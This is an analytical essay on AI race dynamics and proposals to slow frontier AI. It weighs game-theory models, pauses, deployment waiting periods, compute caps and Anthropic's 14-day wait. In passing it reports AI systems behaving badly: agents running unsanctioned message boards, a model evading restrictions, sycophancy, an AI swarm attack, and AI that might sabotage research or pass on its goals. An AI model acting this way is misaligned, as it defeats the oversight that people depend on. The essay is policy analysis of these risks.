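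More teams increase the danger. If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, the chance of disaster at full enmity is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. *Racing to the precipice* finds, surprisingly, that information increases the danger too. If the two teams find out each other's skill, the average chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because they are often nearly level, and when they are, they take hardly any precautions.

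Gan's version also models how long the race takes. Three labs compete for a commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Each lab ignores the harm a catastrophe would do to the others. The race takes 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the research share that was best for all three labs together, the race would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6 per cent.

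Both the 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs from the AI Futures Project, and Gan then set the strength of the competition to match that speed. Under the common rule, the labs would also spend only 0.06 per cent of their compute on capability research, which is close to a halt. So the exact gap between 18 and 69 months doesn't mean much.

Gan's results about weaker remedies are more useful. If one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only partly or not at all. If every lab raises the share of its compute devoted to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 per cent, because the labs respond by racing harder. For the same reason, Gan doesn't expect the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to slow the race. The accord, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

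Sharing research could, in theory, slow the race. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model all of them would slow to the common pace. But real labs would publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

### When would rivals slow down by themselves?

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that care only about profit. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and whenever the stronger firm's AI gets ahead of that research, there is some risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, they can restrain themselves without government intervention. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other.

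The risk of disaster may have to be very high before firms choose not to race. If racing made both firms' profits grow 20 percentage points a year faster than keeping pace with safety research would, it would pay them better unless the chance of disaster was nearly 20 per cent a year. Firms that count only their own losses could therefore accept a risk that hardly anyone else would.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress until they release a model, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Transparency helps here but does harm in Armstrong's 2013 model, because his teams choose their level of safety once, while these firms can watch each other and adjust. Real companies can adjust too, so the newer result is probably the better guide to whether they should disclose their internal models.

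There is also a little evidence about how people behave in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's previous move. We can't predict what a company's board would do from a laboratory game, but the result fits the worry that the lab in second place will take the greatest risks.

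Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, thinks people are too quick to call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does. He works at Anthropic but was giving a personal view. In one of his examples, a country puts the chance of extinction at 50 per cent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes.

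To see what the country should do, suppose it values a world it leads at 100 points, a world its rival leads at 50, a balance between them at 75, and extinction at 0. If both rush, each is equally likely to win. The country can then expect these scores:

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 68 | 20 |
| Country rushes | 50 | 35 |

Each country does best by copying its rival. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part. Two countries that trust each other can both hold back without a treaty, but if each assumes the other will rush, both will rush.

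Enmity can turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. If the country valued a rival-led world at less than about 11 points, it would rush even if its rival held back. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who find it unacceptable to fall behind might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. Carlsmith adds that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may rush regardless of what others do.

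### Building early to avoid a jump

In the 2023 essay that Christiano reviewed, Altman gave a safety reason for building AGI soon. He wrote that an early AGI with a slow takeoff seemed safest. He expected that building AGI sooner would make coordination easier, and would make takeoff slower because there would be less of a compute overhang.

The forum post *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes the strongest case its authors could find for that path, though neither fully accepts it. It argues that nobody can suddenly train a vastly larger model while chips are scarce, and that the few labs at the frontier are all Western and most are worried about safety. Time during takeoff is also more valuable than time before it, because researchers can then study powerful systems and governments can respond to real ones. A leading lab might therefore do well to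 use up spare chips now, accepting earlier AGI in exchange for a longer takeoff.

Altman's argument is weak where it assumes that building early doesn't affect the supply of chips. ChatGPT set off a huge rise in spending on AI, and Martin writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI investment may reach as much as 2.5 per cent of American GDP next year. If takeoff starts in 2027, it will start with far more chips than Altman had in mind, partly because companies like his built early. More developers are also competing now, and Chinese open models are close behind.

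These chips serve customers, but a company could move them to research. By Gan's equation, a lab that already uses half its compute for research would speed up that research only 1.4-fold by giving it nearly all the compute. If a rule had limited research to 5 per cent of the lab's compute and then collapsed, the same move could speed up research more than fourfold.

A commenter on the forum post objected that companies can't choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. This is a fair criticism of any single company's plan, but it is less convincing against a rule that applies to all companies, which could change most of the items in the first table.

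### Does a pause store up a jump?

The overhang argument also counts against pauses, since chips can accumulate while research is stopped. Suppose every lab in Gan's model stops capability research for a year at the start of takeoff but keeps buying chips. When the labs resume, they have four times as much compute and do research twice as fast, so the climb takes 11 months instead of 18. The pause delays the end by only five months and makes the dangerous period shorter and steeper. If the labs also stop adding chips during the pause, the end comes a full year later and the climb still takes 18 months.

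So a pause makes later progress faster unless it also covers chips. It may still be worthwhile, because safety researchers can keep working during it. Gan assumes that a year of their work cuts the danger at every later level of capability by nearly two thirds. That figure comes from fitting the model to another group's guesses, but a pause with an overhang could be worthwhile even if the true benefit were much smaller.

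*Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a forum post, argues that overhang matters little because taking humans out of AI research will speed it up far more. Gan's assumptions support this, since research becomes ten times faster as AI improves, while the year's chips only double its speed. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* raises a different concern, that a pause gives people no extra time with the systems they most need to study. It therefore prefers adjustable limits on research compute, which could stretch out the critical stages.

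The forum post is a reply to Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy and considers a pause a blunder. He thinks conditions are better now than they would likely be when development resumed after a pause, because there is little compute overhang, several developers compete, and democracies control the chip supply. In his reply to the post, he predicts that a pause would badly hurt AI companies without ending the pursuit of advanced AI. Some developers would look for methods that need fewer chips or escape the pause altogether, and governments might lead the next attempt. He also expects any pause passed in Washington to cover only the United States and lack the parts that matter most for safety.

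The post answers that a pause is meant to improve the situation, and that competition between several developers drives the race. It also asks what supporters of audits would do if an audit found that AI was too dangerous to continue. That question is hard to put off because governments may lose the means to act on the answer. MIRI's *The Closing Window* (2026) examines developments that could make it harder for governments to restrain AI later.

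Leicht's prediction about investment also weakens the overhang objection. If a pause ruined the market for AI chips, far fewer chips would be available when the pause ended. His point about new methods is stronger, because a less visible race would be harder to slow down again.

Leicht (2026) is more sympathetic to pacing, which *Putting Pacing Into Practice* describes as choosing how fast AI develops. He thinks it could spare the industry a harsher crackdown. He expects American politicians to try it soon, with or without a deal with China. If nobody has worked out a clever way by then, he thinks they will use a blunt one, such as shutting down a lab or two.

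### How much delay is worth having?

Slowing down also delays the benefits of safe superintelligence, so Carlsmith compares the danger avoided with the harm of waiting. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1 per cent. Even if safe superintelligence would end both, he thinks another year's delay is worth it if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point. He expects the first few years of delay to meet this threshold easily, but is less sure about decades.

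This calculation assumes that everyone slows down and that people can end the slowdown sensibly. Carlsmith is much less confident about real attempts. A single careful company can "burn a lead", using its head start to work on safety, but only until the lead runs out. Hidden projects that benefit from better algorithms could undermine a slowdown between countries. At the pace of algorithmic progress in one estimate he cites, a project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years.

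Deciding when to resume may be even harder. Within one country, a regulator can read a company's secret methods and approve the next model. An international body would need staff whom both the United States and China trusted not to pass those secrets on. The countries could share all their secrets, but then the leader would lose its advantage in algorithms and hidden projects could catch up more easily. They could also stop without a way to resume, but Carlsmith thinks fewer governments would accept that.

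He worries most that international restraint would concentrate power, especially if one country or a single joint project controlled advanced AI. He also worries that democracies could lose ground to authoritarian states. He still wants governments to build the ability to slow down, and thinks a broad coalition could probably hold back the most dangerous AI for at least a few years. That is much less time than some advocates of a halt want, but even two years would be longer than Gan's whole takeoff at full speed.

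### Can the United States afford to slow down?

Fear of losing to China is perhaps the strongest argument in Washington against pacing. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage is its computing power, which he puts at nine times China's, rather than its research lead of a few months. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable AI. The American lab could therefore match the Chinese lab's pace with less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. Even if Chinese AI became just as good, the United States could run about nine times as much AI as China.

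Parrack also thinks that pacing might not slow progress much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A research lead isn't worth much anyway while spies can steal it, and slower progress would give labs time to improve their security.

His argument is fairly convincing about a modest slowdown, but that wouldn't add much time. If a lab in Gan's model cut its research compute 3.5-fold, the climb would take about 26 months instead of 18. China could also pool its chips while American labs kept theirs separate, or obtain more chips if export controls failed. Even if the country could absorb the delay, a lab that made this cut alone would fall behind its American rivals and might be ruined, so the government would have to impose the cut on all of them.

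Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If the talks failed, he would resume development as slowly as he could without losing to China.

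### Companies ask for brakes

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI, and proposed "a global coordination mechanism" to make this possible. It cited treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. All the leading labs would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed down. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that the company gave few details. Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares days before the announcement. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he didn't think the call was genuine and saw no chance of a slowdown.

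Employees across the industry followed on 28 July with an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,200 had signed by the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), and the count has since reached 1,386. Signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They ask the American government to back international work on the technical and political means of controlling the pace of automated AI development, but they don't ask for a slowdown. They explain that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

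That pressure is partly financial. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimates that about 40 per cent of the stock market depends on expectations about AI. In September, Amodei called for slower improvement in capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and the heads of OpenAI, Google's AI work and xAI soon agreed. AI stocks fell that week. Martin notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, though Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale.

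Companies can ask for a common limit and still race until they get one, so the race doesn't prove that the letter was insincere. Their response to a binding limit will be better evidence. But supporters don't all mean the same thing by pacing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as controlling when anyone develops AI above a given capability, whereas Parrack means running research below its maximum speed. In a comment quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the policy writer Dean Ball, who signed the letter, says that he and most signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". At that rate, developers would have less time to fix each fault than they have now.

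## How much time would the proposed speed limits buy?

Most people who call for pacing don't say how much time they want, but Dario Amodei has given a figure. In September 2026 he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to work on alignment.

Amodei thinks a delay would have achieved little in 2023, when an open letter asked AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The models of that time couldn't act coherently as agents and could hardly deceive anyone. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do these things, so researchers can learn from them how alignment goes wrong. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months of his essay, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging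 Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, an extra year or two would at least double the time left before that could happen.

In November Amodei outlined a law that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company that had trained a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially.

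Anthropic has adopted a shorter version on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. It has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend this delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. The delay has already helped it move staff to security work, where they have found and fixed over 18,000 issues in its systems.

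Safety and security researchers can use a new model during the 14 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who have already moved. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei describes all these steps as experiments, so Anthropic could still drop them.

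### Where each limit acts

A company with automated research trains a model, uses it to find better methods, and trains the next model with those methods. A waiting period delays when a new model starts doing research. Delaying a training run postpones the next model while research continues. A cap on computing power slows the research.

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor and so keeps the chain reaction from running away. The comparison is a good one, because a wait hardly affects a slow feedback loop but can slow a fast one a lot. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, at a pace proportional to the ability of the model doing it, and improved models arrive continuously. Ability would then double at these intervals:

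| No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12.3 months | 13.3 months |
| 4 months | 4.3 months | 5.2 months |
| 1 month | 1.3 months | 2 months |

In the last row, a 60-day wait keeps the model doing the research one doubling behind the newest model. It works at half the newest model's pace, so ability takes twice as long to double. A wait also limits how often AI can improve the AI that does the research, to about six times a year with a 60-day wait and about 26 times a year with a 14-day wait.

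Amodei's wait would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", and this wording could weaken the rule. If a gain of less than 10 per cent didn't count, eight successive gains of 9 per cent would nearly double a model's ability without triggering a wait. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests fixing this by comparing each new version with the last model that completed its wait.

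In August, the AI Futures Project proposed a much longer wait. Its best guess was that companies should use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would gain time and also delay the point at which AI could sabotage research or shape the next model to share its goals. Companies would still have to keep the newest model away from capability research, which would be much harder for nine months than for two weeks.

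### What the estimates say

Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's estimates for Amodei's proposals. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if the company kept it up throughout the takeoff. The delayed training run would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low.

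The 60- to 90-day wait would delay the automation of most office work more than the automation of AI research, adding perhaps one and a half to three months between them. This is encouraging because developers could use the added time to study very powerful systems.

All these figures are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. The estimates for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Another reason for caution is that the AI Futures Project's model had given the recent acceleration a very low probability. If the model is wrong about how much AI speeds up research, it will also be wrong about what a wait achieves.

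Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same AI Futures Project model to look further ahead, to superintelligence. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They say the delays are this short because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest one. Because they share a forecasting model with Lifland, their agreement with Lifland isn't independent evidence.

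Each day of waiting therefore delays superintelligence by more than two days, presumably because the wait applies to one generation after another. But 126 days is only about a third of a year, and Amodei wants a year or two. At the same ratio, a year's delay would take a wait of nearly six months, and it would probably take longer, since the 60-day wait adds less delay per day than the 14-day one. The agency in Amodei's proposal would almost immediately have to use its power to lengthen the wait to reach his target.

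The training delay gains so little because Anthropic's research continues during it. If algorithms become three to six times as efficient each year, six more weeks of research would make the January run 14 to 23 per cent more efficient than a November run. The new model would arrive later but would probably be better. The delay may still be worthwhile for the security work done in the meantime, which the estimate doesn't include.

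### A limit on research itself

Capping the share of compute spent on capability research would gain far more time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, another proposal from the AI Futures Project, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that limiting companies to 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. In their example, a company starts with 64 per cent of its compute in capability research and 19 per cent serving customers. The cap would move most of the excess research compute to customers and safety.

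Li Gan's model gives a broadly similar result. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) uses the same equation as the earlier papers, in which research speed rises with the square root of compute. Cutting research's share of compute from 64 to 15 per cent would make research about half as fast and lengthen an 18-month climb by nine months, to 27, counting only the time after AI has fully automated coding.

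The cap's effect would fade as companies bought more chips. If a company's compute doubled every six months, as in Gan's scenario, then after about 13 months 15 per cent of it would equal 64 per cent of what the company had at the start. Better models would also have made research faster by then. To keep progress slow, regulators would have to keep lowering the cap or limit the number of chips too.

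There is some dispute about whether a cap or a wait targets the right part of the problem. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Accounting for this brings AI's share below half and strengthens the case for limiting research compute.

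Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour to the power of 0.55 times compute to the power of 0.45. Cutting compute from 64 to 15 per cent would then nearly halve the pace of progress, even if researchers were as productive as before. A wait would affect only labour, so to slow progress as much it would have to make researchers and their AI helpers about 3.3 times less productive, and replacing the newest model with one that is two weeks older would reduce their productivity by far less than that.

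A wait can still become more powerful later, when AI does most of the work and each new model is much better than the last. For this reason, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine a wait with a cap in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. They think a cap is about as good as a wait or slightly better because it slows progress immediately, though a wait has more long-term benefits. If one were much easier to get adopted, they would support that one.

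Both limits depend on outsiders being able to see what a company does with its computers. Larsen and Dean want companies to log every job, classify it as capability research or something else, and publish the totals after an independent audit. Classification is the hard part, because an experiment on making a model follow instructions might make it both safer and more useful. Larsen and Dean admit that they have no crisp definition, and would count any work that improves capabilities as capability research. That closes a loophole, but some valuable safety work would then count toward the cap.

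### Less danger without delay

More safety research could reduce the danger even if AI arrived just as soon. In Gan's model, a lab starts with 50 per cent of its compute in capability research, 5 per cent in safety research and 45 per cent serving customers. As before, the climb takes 18 months at full speed, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the lab moves some compute from customers to safety research with the best timing, that chance falls to 51 per cent, while customers lose the equivalent of about two months of their average services during the takeoff. A starting chance of 25 per cent falls to 14 per cent.

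In both cases, the extra safety research removes about half of the danger accumulated over the whole takeoff. Timing matters a lot, because with a constant safety share of about 15 per cent, customers lose just as much but the risk only falls from 75 to 58 per cent. The better schedule starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and falls back to 5 per cent by halfway up the capability scale. Starting early helps because early discoveries protect against everything that comes later, and because customers lose less when the lab has fewer chips and its models are less useful.

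The result depends mainly on how much safety research achieves, and Gan had no measurement of that. Gan instead took the AI Futures Project's judgement that a system of safety cases would cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent, and assumed that a year's pause at the start of takeoff would do the same. The model therefore assumes from the start that time spent on safety research is very productive. It also assumes that safety knowledge keeps working on stronger models, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny, and that the danger ends once AI dominates the top experts. Gan describes the numbers as a conditional scenario, so they are better read as consequences of these judgements than as forecasts.

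Gan's finding about where extra safety compute should come from is more useful, because it doesn't depend on whether the risk at full speed is 75 or 25 per cent. If a lab already puts more than about 64 per cent of its compute into capability research, the extra safety compute should come partly from there, even though this delays progress. Otherwise the answer depends on how much of the lab's research compute customers could use once the research was finished. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users, so it doesn't prove that capability research takes more than 64 per cent, but it suggests that taking compute from capability research would reduce the danger with less sacrifice.

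Anthropic seems far from Gan's preferred schedule. Safety work used about 6 per cent of the company's research compute in one week of 2026. Moving 100 staff to safety would help more if they brought a lot of compute with them.

### Are two weeks worth having?

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds Anthropic's 14 days almost insultingly short. In September he compared the race for superintelligence to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and complained that Amodei only wanted to slow to 50. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, now thinks he should have written 85 instead of 50.

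Häggström assumes that Anthropic is six generations of Claude away from losing control and that all progress stops during each 14-day wait, so the waits add up to 84 days. This is more than twice the 37 days that Gould and Bostock found, because in their model older systems continue the research during each wait. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do, and should preferably stop altogether.

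Amodei defends the short wait by arguing that even a limited delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next one, and that Anthropic may lengthen it. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a six-week wait can set Anthropic back against its competitors and still do almost nothing to delay dangerous AI.

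One commenter on that post defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone, arguing that a careful company shouldn't drop out if the chance of a good outcome is 80 per cent when it leads and 60 per cent when anyone else does. The logic is sound, but the numbers are guesses, and every company can persuade itself that it is the careful one. The argument also does little to justify going at full speed, since a company can slow down a fair amount without dropping out.

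Another commenter asked whether the training delay is real. Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and be using its chips for their later training, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders can't currently tell. Someone else replied that a whistleblower would probably expose such a trick after such a public promise. The audited disclosures that Larsen and Dean want would be a more reliable check, and a company could start publishing them without waiting for its rivals or a law.

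Amodei hopes that Anthropic's good practices will spread to its competitors, and admits that this works better if Anthropic is ahead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes the broader objection that Anthropic makes its competitors race by racing ahead itself, and that its best practices are still woefully inadequate.

Lifland thinks the 14-day wait is good practice for a longer one, an advantage the estimates leave out. To carry it out, Anthropic has to decide which models count as an advance, which work counts as capability research, and how to keep its own staff from using a model that would make their jobs easier. Finding the loopholes now is much better than finding them during an explosion. Whether the wait proves to be more than a gesture will depend largely on whether Anthropic lengthens it as its research speeds up. By the simple calculation above,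 14 days would slow monthly doublings to one every 1.3 months, which is still extremely fast.

### How many corrections would fit?

The value of a delay depends on how many faults developers can find and fix in the time it gains. OpenAI needed only five days to withdraw the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, but three to four months passed between its agents' first unsanctioned message boards and its new safeguards. Taking three months as the time for a difficult correction gives these results:

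| Limit | Longest estimated delay | Extra rounds of correction |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 3 days | None |
| 14-day wait | 37 days | Less than half |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 5 months | One, and most of a second |
| 15 per cent cap on research compute | About a year | Four |

The delays in the table are to different milestones, so the comparison is rough. It also leaves out the benefit of examining each new model before it helps build the next. Developers could easily find a fault like GPT-4o's flattery within 14 days, but they might not have found the message boards, which OpenAI's agents used for about two months before the attack. A 60-day wait would at least have given developers a chance to see the mild form of the problem.

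But some faults appear only when a model does real work. OpenAI let staff use its long-running model and discovered that it tended to evade restrictions. If a company can't use a new model for capability research during the wait, it won't see how large groups of agents behave in that research until the wait is over, so it would have to imitate those conditions in its tests. annawang would require the company to spend the wait on safety testing, for ten days at first and perhaps 90 later, because problems with long tasks, memory and swarms of agents are harder to bring out in a short period. Before the wait began, the company would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model, so that it couldn't test one version and then use another.

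Larsen and Dean don't expect even the year gained by a cap to be enough for developers to make superintelligence safe. They would use that year to set up a more durable arrangement, such as Plan A or MIRI's halt. Scott Alexander expects the monitoring devices for Plan A to take one or two years, so a year would be just enough if the work started immediately and went well.
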